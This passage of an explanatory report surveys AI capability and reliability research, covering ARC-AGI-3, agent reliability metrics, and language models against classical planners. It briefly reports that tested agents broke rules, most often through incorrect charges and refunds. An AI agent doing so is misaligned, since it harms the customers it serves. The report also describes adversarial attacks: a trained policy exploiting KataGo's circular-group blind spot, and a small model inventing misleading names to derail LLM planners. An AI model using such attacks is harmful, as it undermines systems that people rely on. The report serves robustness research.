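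ARC Prize also compares Astra's price with the cost of the energy a human brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the electricity for a 90-minute session would cost 0.6 cents, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. By that measure Astra is around 500,000 times as expensive. But Astra's price also helps pay for chips, buildings and staff, while the human figure leaves out food, housing and twenty years of upbringing. The amount paid to testers is more useful for deciding whom to hire, and the energy figure is more relevant to whether the brain learns more efficiently.

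With the standard harness, Astra's run with the most reasoning cost $26,098, about half the $49,791 cost of its run without reasoning. OpenAI's harness reduced costs at every reasoning setting. In the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with OpenAI's.

### Why a perfect score isn't proof of general intelligence

ARC Prize said at the launch that solving ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system was AGI, and repeated this after Astra's result. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The games cover a small part of that range of skills. Unlike most jobs, the games have rules that never change, actions that always have the same effect in the same situation, and levels with a definite end. Astra's poor results with robot arms are enough to show that it doesn't meet the definition.

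Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize warned in April that a developer could generate many imitations of ARC-AGI-3, which would raise scores without improving anything else. Its analysis of Astra does not address this possibility. Such training is less useful because the hidden games differ from the public ones. However, the semi-private games pass through the companies' servers whenever ARC Prize tests a model, which creates a small risk of leaks. The fully private games are safer. The best contest entry, which uses open-source software that runs offline, scored 72.56% on them, and the $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed. But that entry was built for the contest, so its score is weak evidence about general models.

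The result is still important evidence, because a score near 100% means that exploration, modelling, goal-finding and planning all worked well enough together, whereas a low score could have several causes. In April, ARC Prize wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to major innovations were "still well outside our reach". By September, that was out of date for adaptation, at least within games of this kind.

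ARC Prize defends introducing a harder test whenever models pass the last one by saying that the series measures the remaining gap between people and machines, which changes as machines improve. In March, Chollet argued that anyone who thinks AGI is possible should expect it to solve ARC-AGI-3, since ordinary people can. On this view, solving the benchmark is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, so no single benchmark in the series could show that AGI had arrived. The best evidence would be that the series' designers could no longer find anything that people learn more efficiently than machines.

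Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. Separating the two will be hard because AI systems have already contributed to new mathematical proofs. ARC Prize attributes such proofs to the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, so the designers will need tasks that require more than those abilities.

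## Robustness: superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents, and unreliable agents

The games in ARC-AGI-3 have no opponent, so a high score doesn't show how a model would do against someone looking for its weaknesses. Go programs have faced such opponents. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. But *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) recounts how an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, defeated KataGo, an even stronger program, in 2022.

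Average-case performance is how well a system does against the opponents or inputs it usually meets. Worst-case performance is how well it does against the ones it handles worst:

average case = sum over opponents of (how often the opponent turns up × win rate against that opponent)

worst case = lowest win rate against any opponent

Suppose a program wins 99% of its ordinary games, but one opponent in 1,000 knows a trick that beats it 97% of the time. Its average win rate falls only to 98.9%, while its worst-case win rate is at most 3%. A serious weakness can therefore go unnoticed for years if people look only at the average.

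### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and KataGo looks ahead through possible continuations before each move. This look-ahead is measured in visits, and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker started from random play and faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, then versions with more look-ahead. It could feed any position to KataGo's network and use the output to predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't read the network's parameters. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

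The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without look-ahead by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers then gave KataGo a simple rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they ran the same training against the repaired program, the new attacker found a different weakness. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and it won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move even on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

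This attacker plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who would beat those amateurs. No single strength rating can represent this cycle. KataGo and the amateurs also show a double dissociation, since KataGo is far better in ordinary games and the amateurs are far better against this attacker.

### The circular group

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point beside it.

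The attacker first builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, doesn't detect the danger. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring and takes a decisive lead.

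David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspected that the network had learned to judge a group's safety by a local method that breaks down on large rings. A program that passes information from each stone to the next, for example, could go round a ring and count the same empty points twice. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wu pointed out that KataGo consistently fails on problems with a large ring but solves similar ones without it.

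Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the trick by studying records of the attacker's games. He then played without any computer help and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. People had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their program did.

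The trick also works on other programs. The attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against, but people using the same trick have beaten both and two other programs. These players seem to have learned something more general than the attacker's sequences of moves.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include games that start in the middle of a circular attack. These were only 0.08% of the practice games at first, but the original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it started winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences.

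| Program attacked | Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on circular positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More practice of this kind | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice that included two newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Experimental KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
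| New Go program | A different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo still had the weakness after a year and a half of this practice, but the rise from 27% to 56% doesn't mean that it became easier to beat, because the rows involve different attackers.

In the experimental version, the researchers repeatedly trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to resist it. The final program lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks used in its training. They then trained a new attacker, using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo seems to have learned to handle each one separately.

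The experiment in the last row tests Wu's explanation. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players and still lost to the ring attack, so convolution alone can't be the cause. The researchers now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never reach a position that exposes a mistake they all share. They haven't tested this by training a comparable program without self-play.

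The newest KataGo version in these experiments dates from May 2024, and current versions may be harder to beat. But three earlier announcements of progress would each have been premature, because a defence that stops every known attack can still fail against a new one.

### Does the result extend beyond Go?

Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than almost anywhere else, because the programs are far better than people, an attacker has a limited set of legal moves, and playing the game already gives a program practice against an opponent trying to win. If robustness is hard even there, it should be harder in open-ended work. The argument is reasonable, but Go also helps the attacker, who can easily play millions of games, each with a clear winner. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They suggest that training methods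 that have worked in poker and the board game Stratego, and methods that use a varied population of opponents, may be more robust than self-play.

The Go results show that superhuman average performance doesn't guarantee good worst-case performance, but they don't show how large the gap is in a language model. Average and worst-case performance are still related, since more look-ahead makes KataGo stronger in ordinary games and usually harder to exploit.

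Another objection is that the comparison with people is unfair, because nobody can freeze a human player and try millions of strategies on them. A commenter on *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, a LessWrong discussion, imagines a program that travels back in time to play the same professional at the same moment over and over. The commenter isn't sure whether the program would find a blind spot the professional had never noticed, but thinks it might.

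This is a fair point about how the researchers found the weakness. People may well have undiscovered weaknesses too, so the experiment can't show that human players are robust in the worst case. The point is a weaker defence of KataGo's failure to recover, because a novice can learn to avoid the trick from a short explanation, while KataGo kept losing to new versions of it even after training on many examples. The same commenter notes that there was no known way to protect a program without having it play the attacker many times, so part of the difference is in sample efficiency.

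The objection also matters less in practice, because companies release fixed programs that anyone can query repeatedly, and an attacker can study an open program and use the same trick on a closed one. Users of a system that will face such attackers need to know how it performs under this kind of probing.

### Measuring ordinary unreliability

Agents can also fail without an opponent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed measures of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper first appeared in February 2026, and its final version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. The researchers left out 24 other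 airline tasks because of errors in the tasks or their answers.

| Part of reliability | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times under the same conditions | How similar the outcomes, actions and costs are |
| Robustness | Make tools fail, change data formats or reword the instructions | Accuracy after the change divided by ordinary accuracy, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
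| Safety | Have a language model check the record for broken rules | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

Overall reliability is the average of the first three rows. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster. Their terms are narrower than the ones used here, where robustness covers the first two rows. Predictability means knowing when a failure is likely, and safety means limiting the damage, so both are different abilities from robustness.

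The rewording test keeps the meaning of a request but adds features such as typing errors, abbreviations and missing capitals. The correct answer stays the same, as it does when renaming the symbols in a planning problem, so a drop in accuracy shows that the agent depends on how the request is written.

### Two models that both succeed 80% of the time

For each task, the score for consistent outcomes is

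consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half succeed.

Suppose two models attempt ten tasks five times each. Model A solves the same eight tasks on every run and never solves the other two. Model B solves each of the ten tasks on four runs out of five. Both succeed 80% of the time, but A's consistency is 1 on every task, while B's is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

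An employer can find the two tasks that A fails and give them to a person, and A will make no mistakes on the rest. B could fail any of the tasks, so no group of them is safe to give it. If B has an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt, it will get a given task right five times in a row only about 33% of the time.

B is more useful if someone can easily check the answers, because it will solve 96% of tasks within two attempts, while A will never solve more than eight of the ten. The better model depends on the job, and Rabanser and colleagues note that variety is an advantage for brainstorming.

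The formula has two weaknesses. A model that fails every time also scores 1, so the score means little without the model's accuracy. Five runs are also too few to measure inconsistency well. A model that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2 because some tasks would come out mostly right or mostly wrong by luck.

An earlier version of the formula had the opposite problem, because it gave zero to every task with mixed results. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of the February results, used that version and gave a range of 30% to 75% for consistent outcomes. The corrected scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range from 0.55 to 0.87.

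### How reliability changed as accuracy rose

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. There was moderate improvement in customer service and hardly any on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models before them. The tracker's scores for the 15 agents make it possible to check how closely each part follows accuracy, which ranges from 17% to 80%:

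| | Lowest score | Highest score | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.9 |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| Robustness | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.3 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.9 |

Overall reliability correlates closely with accuracy, mostly because it includes predictability, and the formula for predictability partly measures accuracy. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so an overconfident agent can raise that score just by being right more often. Consistency and robustness correlate much more weakly with accuracy. These correlations are rough, since they come from only 15 agents, many from the same model families, but they support treating robustness as a dimension separate from accuracy.

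The size of the gains also depends on how they are measured. From the least to the most accurate agent, the failure rate fell from 83% to 20%, a drop of about three quarters. The shortfall in reliability (1 minus the score) fell more slowly, from 0.31 to 0.15, but that is still a drop of about half.

The parts of each score also changed unevenly. Agents coped well with failed tools and changed formats, though the tests covered only a few such problems. Rewording the instructions hurt performance more, especially on GAIA, where a small misunderstanding can lead an agent to run a completely different search. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but not consistently better at telling which attempts had failed. The most accurate agent on the tracker scored 0.54 at ranking its successes above its failures, where guessing gives 0.5. Newer models also broke fewer rules.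 Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

### Why larger models were often less consistent

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and may use a different one each time. Agents usually took the same types of action in each run but in a different order, which fits this explanation.

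Consistent failure probably explains some of the pattern too. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds only 17% of the time, yet its outcomes are more consistent than those of 10 of the other 14. Differences in settings may also have contributed, because the researchers turned off deliberate randomness where they could, but reasoning models don't let users do this. Comparing large and small models only on tasks that both sometimes solve, with equal randomness, would help separate these explanations.

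### Reliability of the newest models

As of late November, the tracker had no results for models released after spring 2026, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 broke the pattern. Each task also ran with only one harness, and another might have given different results. Rabanser and colleagues admit that if the trend in their February data continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable within three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

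They also consider whether high accuracy will make the other measures unimportant. They estimate that unsupervised work where mistakes are costly needs accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%, partly because even rare failures matter when nobody checks the result. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on Humanity's First Exam when every try had to be correct, which suggests that the newest models still fall short of this even on easy questions.

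## Planning: language models against classical planners

One impossible step can ruin an entire plan, whereas a wrong answer to an easy question loses a model only one mark. But researchers can measure planning precisely, because a short program can check every step.

### A problem with three blocks

A formal planning problem consists of objects, an initial state, actions and a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. All other facts stay the same. The goal is also a set of facts.

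The best-known example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time, and a block is clear if nothing is on top of it. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X on table, X clear, hand empty | Hand holds X | X on table, X clear, hand empty |
| Put down X | Hand holds X | X on table, X clear, hand empty | Hand holds X |
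| Stack X on Y | Hand holds X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | Hand holds X, Y clear |
| Unstack X from Y | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | Hand holds X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty |

Suppose C is on A, B stands beside them on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Working on one half of the goal at a time causes trouble. If the hand puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can move B. If it puts B on C first, A ends up at the bottom of the pile. This plan works:

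1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

No plan is shorter, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) and check plans with a program called VAL. VAL starts from the initial facts and goes through the plan one action at a time, checking each action's preconditions and updating the facts. At the end, it checks whether the goal facts hold. It would reject a plan that began by picking up A, because A isn't clear.

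Finding a plan is much harder than checking one. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, while ten have about 59 million. A classical planner is a program that searches through the possible states. It uses a heuristic, an estimate of how many actions are still needed, to decide which states to explore first. A common way to get this estimate is to solve an easier version of the problem in which actions never make any fact false. Classical planners have competed in the International Planning Competition since 1998, according to *Planner Museum* by Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues.

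### The early failures

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave language models 600 Blocksworld problems with only three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved about 34%. Of 50 people who each tried one of the problems, 39 (78%) found a valid plan.

The researchers then renamed the actions and conditions but kept the rules the same. In the version printed in *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark from the same group, picking up a block becomes "attack". An attack requires "province", "planet" and "harmony", which stand for the block being clear, the block being on the table and the hand being empty. A classical planner treats names as arbitrary labels, so the change has no effect on it. Without a solved example, GPT-4 went from 210 correct plans to one, and it produced none when the names were random strings.

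When VAL reported its errors, GPT-4 found valid plans for 41 of 50 ordinary Blocksworld problems it had previously failed, but for only 5 of 50 when the problems used the misleading names. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was matching patterns rather than reasoning. That was a reasonable conclusion, though the study didn't give the renamed problems to people, who might have struggled too.

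### Newer models on 360 new tasks

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested newer models on much harder problems. The 2026 version covers 360 tasks, with 45 in each of eight domains (families of problems with the same actions) from the 2023 competition. They generated new tasks so that the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks.

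Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. VAL checked the result, and any valid plan counted, however long. The three classical planners in the comparison had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The best of them was Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 competition.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
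|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (a lift with passengers) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
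| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20, so most of the improvement among OpenAI's models came with GPT-5. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best planner. Newer models have since been released and may well do better.

The 11-task lead depends on the choice of domains. Gemini did far better than Scorpion Maidu at making sandwiches but far worse at planning for rovers, which is a double dissociation within planning. Adding a second domain just like Rovers would have put Scorpion Maidu ahead by 265 to 261. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks.

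Corrêa and colleagues note that the language models did best where the same pattern of actions repeats. GPT-5's longest valid plan, for a lift problem, had 1,729 steps. If each step had an independent 99% chance of being right, a plan that long would succeed about once in 35 million attempts. GPT-5 must therefore have been far more accurate than 99% at each step, probably because it could follow a routine.

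The clearest advantage of classical planners is that they need much less computing power. They run on a single processor core and typically solve a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the best model on ARC-AGI-3 when that benchmark came out, with a score of only 0.4%. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the rules and the goal, whereas a PDDL file provides both. A classical planner can't start without written rules. Differences in the harness may account for some of the gap, but the gap suggests that planning with known rules is quite separate from working out unknown ones.

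### What happens when the names change

With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer. The researchers could read Gemini's reasoning, which consistently identified the original domain from its structure in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport but never in the other four domains. For example, it recognised a grid with movable objects as Sokoban.

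With random names in place of ordinary ones, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it recognised (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in the four it didn't (134, down from 141). If recognition explained its high score, it should have lost more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise. It can therefore plan with unfamiliar symbols, at least when the rules are complete. Each model had only one attempt per task, so small differences between these scores mean little. In Transport, for example, Gemini solved four more tasks with random names than with ordinary ones.

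Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi found a much larger effect in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026). They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older and weaker model, on 40 small Blocksworld problems that take at most ten actions. As they replaced more of the names with meaningless ones, the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. Every version used the same problems with the same shortest plans, so the names must have caused the drop. Qwen always attempted an answer, but it produced more actions that were badly written or impossible.

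The size of the effect is uncertain because the study used only 40 problems. The model was also limited to 2,048 tokens per answer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro could use up to 65,536 reasoning tokens. It wrote substantially more on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached that limit. The two studies are compatible if a strong model with enough tokens to reason can work around missing clues and a weaker one can't. But strength doesn't fully explain the results, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved about as many ordinary tasks as DeepSeek-R1 but lost only 12% of them when the names changed.

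Misleading names can impair a language model's planning more than meaningless ones. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail. In a simple task of finding a key and unlocking a door, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 83% of the time with ordinary names, 73% with random English words and 14% with the invented names. In Blocksworld the figures were 89%, 56% and 33%.

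When asked, DeepSeek-R1 could usually work out what the invented names meant, and it planned well using its own translation, but it had trouble translating and planning at the same time. As with KataGo, good results on ordinary problems hid a weakness that a trained attacker could find. Feedback helps but does not always overcome this weakness. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a system that uses the open model gpt-oss-120b to repair its plans repeatedly. The system solved every Blocksworld problem with ordinary names or gibberish, but only 76.7% of those with misleading English words.

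### One box in a corridor

In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) found that language models failed on some problems that require hardly any planning. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The SokoBench maps are corridors one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between, so the player only has to keep moving in one direction the right number of times.

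In tests, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b all did reasonably well in short corridors, but their accuracy fell consistently when a solution needed more than about 25 moves. The models saw each corridor as a drawing made of typed characters and often miscounted its length, which seems to have been the main cause of the decline. With a 2% chance of miscounting at each square, a model would get about 60% of 25-square corridors right but only 13% of 100-square ones. In long corridors, the models also tended to repeat the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

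Access to a classical planner helped GPT-5-mini only modestly. The model had to describe the corridor in PDDL. Its descriptions rarely had syntax errors, but many had the wrong number of squares, so the planner produced correct plans for a different corridor.

In the first version of their paper, Monti and colleagues suggested "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". In the published version, they instead blame errors that build up when a model writes its answer in a single pass. This fits the evidence better, since GPT-5 has produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps. GPT-5 also solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks in the larger study, some of which had dozens of boxes. GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-5-mini, and the PDDL files named every square, so it didn't have to count characters in a drawing.

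### Planning may be more than one ability

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of planning separately, using 1,040 questions and open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Some questions were about a single step, such as whether an action is possible now or what it would change. Others were about everything that could happen later, such as whether a fact can ever become true or whether every plan must make it true at some point. In the three-block problem, for example, the hand must hold C at some point in every plan.

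Larger models and longer reasoning improved the answers about single steps but hardly improved the others. Two non-compensatory abilities, where strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other, explained the results only slightly better than a single ability did. Accuracy on answers held out from the fit rose from 84.7% to 86.1%.

If the same split exists in larger models, it could help explain why they do well at repetitive tasks and worse at Sokoban. A long routine mostly requires getting each step right. In Sokoban, a player also has to notice when a push would trap a box and make the puzzle unsolvable. But nobody has tested for the split in models as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

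### Shortest plans

A valid plan can be far longer than necessary. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal arrangement. Corrêa and colleagues think classical planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning, which requires a shortest plan.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for language models. In most of its Blocksworld problems, each tower contained at most one block named in the goal. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with over 100 blocks named in the goal. A classical planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems, though it had only 60 seconds for each.

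Across the tests that increased the number of goal blocks, about 58% of Gemini's plans were valid but only 21% were the shortest possible, which seems inconsistent with the paper's claim of near-perfect precision. The restriction also made the shortest plan easy to work out, because the hand could dig out each block separately and then stack it. When each tower contained two goal blocks, only 10% of the plans were the shortest possible, and valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

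The search method A* can guarantee a shortest plan. For each state, it adds the number of actions taken so far to a heuristic's estimate of how many remain, and it explores the state with the lowest total first. If the heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates, A* won't return a plan when a shorter one exists, because the states on the shorter plan would have lower totals and be explored first.

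Language models can now write such heuristics. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write one for each domain, along with a proof that it is admissible, which the proof checker Lean then verified. For the lift problems, the heuristic was

h = 2W + R + F

where W is the number of passengers waiting, R is the number aboard and F is the number of other floors the lift still has to visit. A waiting passenger must board and leave, a passenger aboard must leave, and reaching each floor takes at least one move. With two passengers waiting, one aboard and four floors to visit, h = 4 + 1 + 4 = 9.

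The proof establishes that h is zero once everyone has arrived and that no action lowers it by more than one. A state with h = 9 therefore needs at least nine more actions. Unlike any number of test cases, the proof covers every lift problem that meets its stated assumptions, regardless of size.

With these heuristics, LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition tasks optimally, while the leading planner, Scorpion, solved 221. In three domains that were not public before the experiments, LeanPlan solved 67 of 270 tasks and Scorpion solved 51. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) get the same guarantee by a different method. Their language model writes programs that simplify a problem in ways that can never produce an overestimate.

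This approach also takes much less computation, since a model writes the heuristic once and an ordinary search program handles every new task. Jendrik Seipp, who worked on several of these studies, told ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that using a language model as the planner is still rarely the best choice. Search with model-written heuristics can also work well when any valid plan will do. On Corrêa's online *leaderboard*, search with heuristics written by GPT-5 solved all 90 lift problems, while GPT-5 solved only 35 of 45 similar ones by writing the plans itself. Such results measure the model's programming as well as its planning, and the search program does much of the problem-solving.

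Optimal planning remains hard even with this help, since LeanPlan left more than two thirds of the competition tasks unsolved. LeanPlan's proofs also don't certify that a problem has no solution. A guarantee applies only to the problem as described. If the description is wrong, as in many of GPT-5-mini's corridors, the planner may return a provably shortest plan that fails in the real environment.

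## World modelling: testing whether a system can predict its environment

A PDDL file is a world model written by hand. An agent without one has to learn how its environment works, and it is then hard to tell what the agent has learned.

### Meanings of "world model"

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that researchers use the term for very different things. Three are especially common:

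| Meaning | Takes in | Produces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned simulator | A state and an action | The next state | The model that EfficientZero V2 learns of each Atari game |
| Video generator | Earlier images, sometimes with actions | The next images | Genie 3, which generated practice scenes for SIMA 2 |
| Knowledge implicit in a policy | A situation and a goal | An action | An agent that learned only to act, but acts as if it knew the consequences |

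A policy determines which action an agent takes in each situation. Some researchers also use "world model" for a network's internal record of the current state, such as its record of a game board. This record doesn't predict anything by itself.

Zhu distinguishes between models that learn by watching and models that learn how an environment responds to actions. Watching shows what usually happens next, which isn't always what an action would cause. A model trained on street scenes might learn that rain tends to follow when people open umbrellas, and predict rain whenever somebody opens one. Language models have mostly learned from descriptions, which often include both actions and their results. Predicting the next words means predicting an outcome if the text describes a situation and an action, or choosing an action if it describes a situation and a goal.

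### A proof that general agents contain a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently general agent must learn a model of its environment. If an agent reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how the environment behaves. This limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, so an agent can act intelligently by looking around instead of predicting.

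The proof makes four assumptions about the environment:

- It has a finite number of states and at least two actions.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent always sees the whole current state.

The agent must also be deterministic, which means that it always makes the same choice when its history and goal are the same. Two numbers describe its competence. The goal depth n is the largest number of subgoals that it can handle in sequence. The failure rate δ compares it with the best possible agent:

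chance of achieving the goal ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

The theorem requires this for every goal up to depth n, including goals that offer alternatives, though the proof itself uses only a small set of them. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and P̂ the estimate from the agent's choices. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.35, an agent with n = 100 and δ = 0.1 reveals P to within about 0.07. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, but it reveals P just as precisely if n is 1,000. Even an agent that usually fails therefore needs an accurate model to achieve this success rate on long goals.

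The bound is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the agent with n = 100 and δ = 0.1 could be wrong by 0.0047, almost five times the probability. An agent can meet the theorem's conditions and still have a very poor model of rare accidents.

### Recovering a probability from a sticking door

A toy world has two states, door open and door shut, and two actions, push and pull. Pulling always shuts an open door. Pushing a shut door opens it with probability 0.35, because the door sticks. An observer wants to learn this probability from an agent that has experience with the door.

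The observer can do this by offering the agent two ways to succeed. The door starts open, and the agent's first action commits it to one of them:

- Push first, and then at most k of the next 20 pushes on the shut door must open it.
- Pull first, and then more than k of those 20 pushes must open it.

The agent can't affect how often the door sticks, so the best it can do is choose the more likely alternative.

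| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 75% | Pull |
| 6 | 42% | 58% | Pull |
| 7 | 60% | 40% | Push |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | Push |

The observer repeats the offer with different values of k and sees the best agent switch from pulling to pushing at k = 7. This happens only if the true probability is between about 0.33 and 0.38. More pushes would narrow the range.

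Goals that take only one step don't reveal the probability that pushing a shut door will open it. An agent that has to open the door on its next move should push whether that probability is 0.01 or 0.99. Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this, so an agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a world model.

They also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

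### Random choices and hidden states

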